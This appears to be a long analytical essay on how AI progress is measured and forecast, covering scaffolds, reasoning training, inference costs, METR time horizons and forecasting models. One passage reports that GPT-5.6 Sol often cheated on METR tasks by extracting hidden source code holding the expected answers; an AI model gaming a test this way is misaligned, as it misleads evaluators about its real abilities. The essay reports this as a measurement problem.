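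The lag between the best custom system and a model on ARC-AGI-3 depends on whether the developer's own context features count as part of the model. AVO, the custom system, reached 100% on 21 August, and Astra reached 99.9% twelve days later in the Provider Adapter harness, which includes those features. If they count, a model had practically caught up in under two weeks. If only the Standard harness counts, Astra scored 62.7% and was still 37 points behind.

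A lower milestone also gives a lag for the Standard harness. On 18 May a custom system that kept learning from one game to the next scored 63.1%, according to the community leaderboard, which ARC Prize does not normally verify. Three and a half months later, Astra came within half a point of that score in the Standard harness. Both lags compare a system's score on the public games with a model's score on the semi-private ones, so they are even rougher than the four from the older puzzles.

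## Reasoning training and computation spent on answering

Even when an evaluator holds the scaffold fixed, models can still differ in how their developers trained them after pretraining and in how much they write before they answer. Both have changed a great deal since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

### What pretraining alone would have shown

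A measure of base models in the strict sense would leave out both changes. Nobody publishes such a series for the frontier, because the leading companies mostly release only post-trained models. Epoch AI offers the nearest substitute, with separate ECI trend lines for the reasoning and non-reasoning models that set records. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line rises 6. The non-reasoning models also had ordinary post-training, so a line for pretraining alone might rise even more slowly.

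| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

GPT-4.5 is the last model on the non-reasoning line. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* reports that it used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and checked whether the extra compute had produced the expected improvement. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024. Training methods can't have changed much in that time, so the differences between the models show roughly how much compute alone improves performance. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that relationship predicted. It was also 2 points above Epoch's non-reasoning trend.

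But o1 was two months older and scored 5 points higher. An Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes OpenAI also thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", the nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pretraining still improved models, but it had become an expensive way to do so.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the economics with rough figures, supposing that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would add $400 million. Tripling the post-training with the new reasoning techniques would add only $4 million and help at least as much. A developer could also use those techniques to match GPT-4.5 with only $20 million of pretraining. Epoch concludes that OpenAI probably put its effort into post-training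 a smaller model, and that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. A forecast based on training compute alone would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 scored 12 points higher.

Gains from so little extra compute can't last. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and tripling it at that point would double total training compute. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

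Pairs of models built on the same base show the effect of reasoning training more directly. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 with an ECI of 133.1. DeepSeek-R1, trained from the same base to reason at length, followed less than four weeks later with 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model, which scored 139.0 without extended reasoning and 144.8 with it. A strict base-model measure would give both models in each pair the same score. The differences of about 6 or 7 points equal about a year of progress on the non-reasoning line.

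### Slowdown and acceleration in the same data

In data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. Yet during that period, news outlets announced that scaling was dead, after GPT-4.5 disappointed people and GPT-5 turned out to be the smaller effort of the two.

Observers had reason to report either a slowdown or an acceleration, depending on whether they watched the returns on pretraining or the best post-trained model. Extending the non-reasoning trend line to June 2026 gives an ECI of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. About 5 points of the gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning trend lines already existed when the first reasoning models appeared. The other 13 or 14 accumulated because the reasoning line is steeper.

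But the extended line is probably too low. Epoch counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the slower line includes no later models. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that did not reason at length, scored 140.6 in July 2025, almost 3 points above the extended line.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series, measured how well they predicted the next six months, then repeated the test with more data. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't determine the present rate precisely.

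The timing fits less neatly than this suggests, since April 2024 is five months before o1-preview. This may be because a trend line that can bend but not jump has to start bending early to reach the higher level. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024, but this isn't fully independent confirmation because the ECI includes METR's results among its benchmarks.

Progress did not accelerate on every measure. On WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. That series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the fit could have missed a change. Epoch also points out that the three accelerating measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A forecaster who applies the faster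 ECI trend to legal advice or management assumes that the speedup carried over to work that is harder to check.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. If they are right, reasoning training is a form of elicitation, and the base model limits how much the training can add. If the training teaches new abilities, that limit is higher or does not exist.

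The usual test gives a model many tries at each problem. Its pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k tries is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 2% chance per try, the probability of failing 100 times in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so pass@100 is about 87%.

Suppose a base model has that 2% chance on every problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, it solves four fifths of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the rest. With one try per problem, the trained model scores 48% and the base model 2%. With 100 tries, the trained model levels off at 80%, while the base model scores 87%.

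Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found real models that behaved like this. They compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded attempts whose final answer was correct. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school exercises to competition problems. The base models got no worked examples in their prompts, so that only the training would differ.

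With one try, the trained models always did better than the base models. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On a science and mathematics test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. On a competition exam, some trained models led by almost 30 points with one try but fell behind when both were given more tries.

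A model that guesses often enough will sometimes hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They checked 25 school-level problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found that it had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also found that the base models assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the base models and stayed within their limits. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did expand what a model could solve.

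Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace the limit to how a common training method, GRPO, assigns credit. The method scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the model makes eight attempts at a problem and one succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. Training pushes the model towards the method that worked. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a 2% success rate, that happens in 85% of groups of eight, so the model learns little from problems just beyond its ability.

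Their remedy is to give the model 256 tries at each problem and pick 20 problems that it barely solves or just fails to solve. A stronger model supplies worked solutions to these, and ordinary reinforcement learning follows. They ran three rounds of this on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points, consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings.

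The result shows that a small number of worked solutions can be enough to add ability. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone adds ability, because the solutions came from a stronger model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that training on such solutions helps. Cai and colleagues use "base model" loosely, as at least three of their five starting models had already had post-training. They cite two other kinds of reply to Yue and colleagues. Some studies get more favourable results by checking the reasoning as well as the final answer, and one reports that longer, carefully controlled training expands the range of solvable problems.

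These experiments used small models and short problems. On long tasks, the distinction between gaining a new ability and using an existing one more reliably may stop mattering. If a task has 100 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time would succeed about once in five billion tries, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed in 37% of its tries. Training that only made each step more reliable would have made a practically impossible task feasible. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly claims that more reinforcement learning has let real models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not have done before with any amount of computation spent on answering.

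High pass@k is also useful only where someone or something can pick out the right answer. A refinement loop on ARC-AGI can do this, but a client with 100 legal opinions usually can't. For most purposes, then, a forecaster should count first-try gains from reasoning training as progress, whatever their origin, though the origin matters for how long the progress can continue. Even if the base model sets the limit, there may be room for improvement, because Yue and colleagues found that the trained models' first-try scores were far below the base models' scores with 256 tries under all six training algorithms they compared.

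### What the extra computation costs

Inference compute can vary even when the scaffold is fixed, because a reasoning model may write far more than its predecessor before answering. A model-level series can therefore rise partly because each new model uses more compute, just as a system-level series can.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They recovered past token prices from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics test.

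The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the best model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both can happen at once because a higher score may take much more computation. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, setting the record costs ten times as much as before. The estimated price trend for SWE-bench Verified is very uncertain, with a 90% interval that runs from a rise of nearly half each year to a fall by a factor of 32.

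Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues that rising inference costs will slow AI progress. According to Epoch AI's February 2026 reply, he reasons that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for more computation to get the benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users. A $100 million training run adds ten cents to each of a billion queries, or one cent to each of ten billion, but an extra dollar of inference per query remains a dollar however many people use the model.

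Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. His evidence is a chart of mathematics exam scores that OpenAI published with o1. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning compute 100-fold raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so gaining 60 points through training would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. Without rounding the second gain to half the first, the figure is about 4,000 times. If more training adds little and users won't keep paying for longer answers, progress should slow.

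Epoch AI accepts that inference compute is often the cheaper way to improve a score, but thinks Ord's estimate of the returns to training rests on too little evidence. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the chart the estimate relies on, and a better training algorithm can more than double the slope. Epoch also doubts that high costs will persist. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is a rate of about fivefold a year. If costs fall tenfold a year, the fastest rate Epoch considers, a job that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it will cost $500 two years later.

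This is a good answer to the claim that the burden is permanent, but it doesn't fully answer the claim about slowing. Falling prices make last year's abilities cheap, but they keep the record rising at its old speed only if developers also keep spending more at the frontier. Epoch AI concedes that its trend may overstate how fast costs are falling, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on real work. In a separate analysis, it expects a shortage of computing capacity to raise the price of frontier access, while ordinary users move to smaller models that soon catch up.

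Costs can also rise because models are doing bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same job and argues that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as horizons have grown. If the person costs $100 an hour, a model would cost $30 for a 10-hour task and $300 for a 100-hour task, which is ten times as much for work worth ten times as much. On this evidence, Ord's warning applies more to fixed exams, where the questions stay the same length while the answers grow, than to time horizons.

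### Plotting score against cost

An evaluator can see how much of a trend comes from spending by running each system at several budgets and plotting score against cost per task, with cost on a logarithmic scale. Joining the results that no other system beats on both score and cost gives a curve for that date. If this is repeated each year, the vertical distance between curves shows how much the score at a fixed budget has risen, and the horizontal distance shows how much the cost of a fixed score has fallen. A chart of record scores uses only the highest point of each curve, so it can't show whether a record rose because the curve improved or because the budget grew.

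The evaluator should record the actual cost, because reasoning settings are a poor guide to it. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra cost less at maximum effort than with reasoning switched off.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the separate contributions of time and spending by fitting two equations:

log-odds of score = a + b · years

log-odds of score = a + b′ · years + c · log₁₀(cost)

The first gives the total trend and the second gives the trend at a fixed cost. The paper fits them to the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. It doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but base 10 roughly reproduces its price declines.

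| Benchmark | Yearly gain in log-odds | Yearly gain at fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 |

On GPQA Diamond, rising costs account for nearly half of the trend. With rising costs included, a score would climb from 50% to 90% in 20 months, but at a fixed cost it would take 39. Spending mattered much less on the other two benchmarks. On the mathematics test, a model costing 10 cents to run matched the score of a one-dollar model from about three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming without directly raising inference costs, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's view that reinforcement learning works mainly through longer outputs.

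The figure of one half depends on which models are fitted. The GPQA Diamond sample includes many cheap models that never held the record. For the seven record-setters alone, the yearly gain was 1.00 whether or not the equation included cost. Seven models are too few to show that spending made no difference, but a chart of records would use only those seven. If their gain of 1.00 were compared with the 0.68 at fixed cost, spending would account for about a third of the trend.

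The GPQA Diamond estimates can illustrate what a chart of records hides. Each year adds 0.68 to the log-odds and each tenfold increase in cost adds 0.57. Suppose the best system scores 50% at $1 per run, and compare a fixed budget with one that grows tenfold each year:

| Year | Score at $1 | Record score | Cost of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | $1 |
| 1 | 66% | 78% | $10 |
| 2 | 80% | 92% | $100 |

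The record gains 1.25 a year in log-odds. If users refuse to pay more than $100, its growth drops to 0.68 a year, even though research is advancing as fast as before. A forecaster with only the record scores would not anticipate the slowdown, but one with both columns could ask how long budgets will keep growing.

A cap set in dollars lets systems use more computation each year as chips get cheaper, which suits a forecast of what people can afford. Isolating the effect of better algorithms requires holding computation fixed instead. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given score by a factor of about 3 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and stronger competition between suppliers.

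For agents, a single dollar limit also penalises long tasks. At Redwood's 3% of human cost, and with human work priced at $100 an hour, a cap of $5 per task covers work that takes a person up to about 100 minutes. A 10-hour task would cost $30 at the same rate, so a system able to do it would fail under the cap, and the fixed-cost trend would flatten just as the system became more useful. Setting the cap as a share of what a person would charge for each task avoids this, and still shows when a system does better only by spending more on the same work.

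## Which forecasts rest on which measure

A forecast that extends a trend covers only what the trend measures. Forecasts based on training compute leave out scaffolds unless the forecaster adds them, while METR's time horizons are measured on models running in a fairly simple scaffold. Forecasting questions about what AI will achieve by some date usually count any system that achieves it. Few forecasters say whether they mean a model or a system, so readers have to work it out from the unit the forecast uses.

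### Training compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, partly by comparison with the human brain. She then projected chip prices, algorithms and budgets to find when somebody could afford the training run, and got a median of about 2050. Her unit, training computation, is a model-level measure, and she chose it because people can estimate the price and supply of computation years ahead.

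Tom Davidson, who also led the survey of post-training enhancements, used a similar unit in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His "effective compute" multiplies the operations used in training by the improvement in algorithms. But his milestones describe systems. He counts AI as readily able to perform a task if a firm could profitably hand the task over to it after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Because the milestones already include that work, a forecaster who added a separate gain for scaffolds would count some of it twice.

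One can convert a compute forecast into a forecast about systems by dividing the training requirement by the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gain of 5 brings the forecast date forward by log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7 years, or about eight months. This is small next to the decades of uncertainty in Cotra's estimate.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner counted gains from systems separately from growth in compute. He expected training compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms to add about as much again. He called the separate gains "unhobbling", meaning the removal of whatever keeps a model from using its abilities. This includes training a model to follow instructions, letting it reason step by step, and giving it tools, a longer context and a scaffold. He cited METR tests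 in which GPT-4 solved 5% of agent tasks as a base model, 20% as released, and nearly 40% with later post-training, tools and scaffolds.

The roughly five orders of magnitude he expected between 2023 and 2027 come from computation and algorithms alone. He never converts unhobbling into the same unit, so his headline total doesn't count these gains twice. His evidence does overlap, though. He illustrates better algorithms with a roughly thousandfold fall in the cost of scoring 50% on a mathematics benchmark, and some of that fall came from better post-training, which he also lists under unhobbling. The overlap is probably small, since his estimate for algorithms relies mainly on studies of pretraining.

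In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects another jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The earlier jump included turning a base model into a chatbot, so the comparison holds only if "unhobbling", his term for changes that unlock a model's existing capabilities, produces gains again. He expects it to as chatbots become agents. Without those gains, his forecast for 2027 would be a much more knowledgeable chatbot instead of the "drop-in remote worker" he predicts.

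### METR's trend

METR measures AI progress in human working time because people find the unit intuitive and it spans several orders of magnitude. METR mainly wanted to estimate how fast the time horizon was growing. The original extrapolation had AI reaching a horizon of 167 hours, a working month, in 2030, and METR cares more about that date than about any one model's horizon.

In January 2026 METR released a new version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The overall doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the recent trend became steeper. The last column below is a simple extrapolation from the new figure for Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes in November 2025, and isn't a METR forecast.

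| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

(METR didn't retest models from before 2023, so the first row joins their old results to the new ones.)

A scaffold that doubled every model's horizon would make each forecast date earlier by one doubling time, which is three to six and a half months. Fitting the trend to different years moves the date by 17 months. In extrapolations of METR's chart, the choice of years therefore matters more than the choice between model and system, unless the scaffold's gain is growing over time.

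Forecasters have used both the faster and the slower trend. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and gave a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, started from the slower trend, which implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent speedup was real, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. By March, she thought this forecast was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had been measured at about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

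### Changes in METR's scaffolds

METR's scaffolds have changed along with its tasks. With the new version it also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see what difference this made, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
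| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect, and METR takes this as evidence that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. The effect on the trend is modest, with the horizon doubling every 113 days in Vivaria and every 102 days in Inspect between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, which were released about 18 months apart. On the new tasks, each of the three models that METR ran in both had almost identical results in the two.

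The largest scaffold effect in METR's reports is one where its own scaffold did better than the developer's. In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold and under an hour in OpenAI's Codex. The comparison is rough because the two runs used somewhat different tasks, and METR suspects that Codex suits slightly different ways of working. METR's later test of commercial scaffolds found no clear difference, so there is little reason to think METR's trend would rise much if it switched to the developers' own products.

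### How precise the horizons are

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure by removing a penalty on steep slopes that had made its fitted curves too shallow. This lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, so at the fastest trend it delays a forecast by about a month.

Other choices matter more. According to METR (2026), reasonable alternatives to its S-shaped curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research problems on which it did very well. The human times are also rough, since METR measured them for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

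Errors in the human time estimates have little effect on the slope of the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled testers took the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

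A different problem could affect the slope directly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks are for AI without assuming a particular relationship between difficulty and the time the tasks take people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

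GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Part of the speedup since 2024 may therefore come from models crossing the easy stretch. That can't explain all of it, because the horizon still doubled about every 113 days beyond that stretch, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, much faster than the long-run doubling time of 196 days.

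By mid-2026 the test was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts those attempts as failures, as it usually does, the model's horizon is about 11 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

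In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the old and new tasks are comparable, a horizon of about a working week is close to Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of the year.

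The update also tested judgement, and models did much worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A forecaster who applies the 3.6-month doubling time to all research assumes that judgement improves as fast as programming.

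### One agent or several

Some heavy users of coding agents object that METR tests one model in a light scaffold. They say they use several models at once, giving each the jobs it does best, with full internet access and a codebase arranged to suit agents. If people get the most out of AI this way, METR's chart understates what systems can do.

The time horizon leaves out some of the benefits of using a team of agents. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task. A system that solved all thousand overnight would be extremely useful, but that wouldn't give it a longer time horizon. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks also don't involve working or competing with other agents.

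METR estimated an upper bound on how much a system could gain by choosing the right agent for each task. It imagined a composite agent that did as well on each task as whichever real agent had done best. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. The difference is 1.9 doublings, or between six months and a year of progress, depending on the trend. The true gain from choosing would be smaller, because METR picked the best agent for each task after seeing the results, some of which were due to luck. The calculation doesn't cover agents that check and build on each other's work, which might solve tasks that none of them can solve alone.

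### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also starts from METR's horizons. Witkin quotes it calling them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The project's forecasting model estimates when an AI company will have an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the company's programmers. That estimate depends on how long a horizon the job requires and on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

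Suppose the horizon has to double n more times, the first doubling takes d months, and each one after that takes r times as long as the one before. The total is

d · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months,

or simply n · d when r is 1. With eight doublings to go and four months for the first, the wait is 32 months if r is 1, 23 months if r is 0.9 and 46 months if r is 1.1. A scaffold that saved one of the eight doublings would bring the date forward by only two to eight months.

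The AI Futures model has a parameter much like r, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". According to METR, changing it can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to settle its value. This uncertainty is far larger than any plausible difference between forecasts based on models and forecasts based on systems.

In 2026 the project's updates also factored in coding uplift (how much faster people program with AI) and AI companies' revenue. Both reflect whole systems in use. A programmer's speed depends on both the model and the tool around it, such as Claude Code or Codex, and customers pay for finished products. A better scaffold could therefore raise uplift and revenue without changing METR's chart. A forecaster can use both measures to check the horizon trend, but multiplying the horizon by the uplift would count the model's improvement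 twice.

Converting one measure into the other is also hard. METR notes that doubling the horizon doesn't double the work people can hand over, because an AI that fails half as often may fail in ways that take longer to fix. Estimating a speedup requires records of the time people spend prompting, waiting and checking.

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows how much the measures can differ. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as normal. Yet the company's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The first figure is people's own estimate of a system's value to them, while the second is a model-level measure that includes models Anthropic hasn't released.

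METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi places this finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and a naive extrapolation gives less than a year until AI fully takes over its own development. Others disagree about the cause. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the speedup to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, the speedup will last only as long as the spending keeps growing.

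### Records of real work

Naam mainly objects that benchmark horizons are a poor measure of performance on real work. He uses the success rates that Google and OpenAI publish for agents on the companies' own research tasks to estimate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

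These records come from complete systems, but they aren't system-level measures in the usual sense, because nobody searched for the best setup. They show what skilled staff achieve with the tools they have, which can be much less than a model alone achieves on a tidy benchmark.

At a 50% success rate, the gap between OpenAI's and METR's figures is smaller and can mostly be explained. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the 50% horizon in October was probably under three hours. METR's latest figure is about 40 hours. But METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam reports estimates that an expert could be as much as ten times faster, which would reduce METR's figure to about four hours. At an 80% success rate, Naam's figures still differ by at least a factor of three after the same correction.

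OpenAI's data also allow a rough estimate of how fast achievable task length grew. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In log-odds, these are gains of 1.05 and 1.28. Doubling task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. Dividing the gains by these reductions gives between 1.5 and 2.8 doublings in seven months, or one every 2.5 to 4.6 months, which is in line with METR's trend.

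Naam's finding of slow growth can also be true, because agents improved more on long tasks than an 80% horizon would show. Someone who needs reliable help with short jobs would have seen less progress than someone willing to let an agent try a long job and discard the failed attempts. Agents also did better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

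### Hacking and token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimates time horizons for hacking tasks. The relevant measure would be the best system an attacker could assemble, but every test needs a limit, usually a number of tokens.

A fixed token limit can change the measured growth rate of time horizons as well as their level. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months. Because long attacks use more tokens, the limit might leave the 1-hour measurement unchanged but reduce the 16-hour one to 8 hours. The measured horizon would then double only three times in 16 months, or once every 5.3 months. If an evaluator later raised the limit for new models alone, progress would falsely appear to accelerate suddenly.

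The effect of a larger token limit depends on the task. On METR's tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, although METR allowed 32 million. On a simulated attack on a company network, the institute reported in early 2026 that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs no special skill to pay for more tokens, so a cyber trend measured at a fixed limit is better read as a lower bound.

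### Expert panels and question sites

Surveys and forecasting sites define their own milestones, so the answer is in the rules. Since 2020 Metaculus, a site where people submit and update probabilities, has asked when somebody will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person
- assemble a complicated model car from its instructions
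- score at least 75% on every subject in the MMLU exam and 90% on average
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The rules exclude a system built from parts that each specialise in one of these tests. A general model in a scaffold with tools would count, though it would need a robot for the car test. A custom system built around one benchmark, like many of those on the ARC-AGI leaderboards, would not count. The forecast date would presumably be earlier if the rules allowed specialised parts, and nothing could qualify if they allowed only a bare language model.

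The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts, has often asked what AI will achieve. In one scenario for 2030, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. Any system that did this would count, however many models it contained and whoever wrote the scaffold. Respondents who base their answers on model-level trends therefore need to add the gains from scaffolds, while those who judge by the best products they have used have already included them.

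### Risk thresholds

Developers also rely on a forecast when they decide whether a model is safe to release, because people may later build better scaffolds for it. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer for this reason. If T is the horizon at which a model would become dangerous and G is the largest factor by which later scaffolds could multiply its horizon, the tested horizon should be below T / G. A developer that publishes the weights needs a larger G because it can't take them back, while one that serves the model from its own computers can retest it and restrict access.

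METR worked out a margin of this kind for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, mainly to allow for further development at OpenAI over the following six months:

1. METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible horizons for the model and growth rates for OpenAI's models.
2. It moved each starting point back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had had equally capable models in internal use before the release.
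3. It extended every combination forward and took the 97.5th percentile, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

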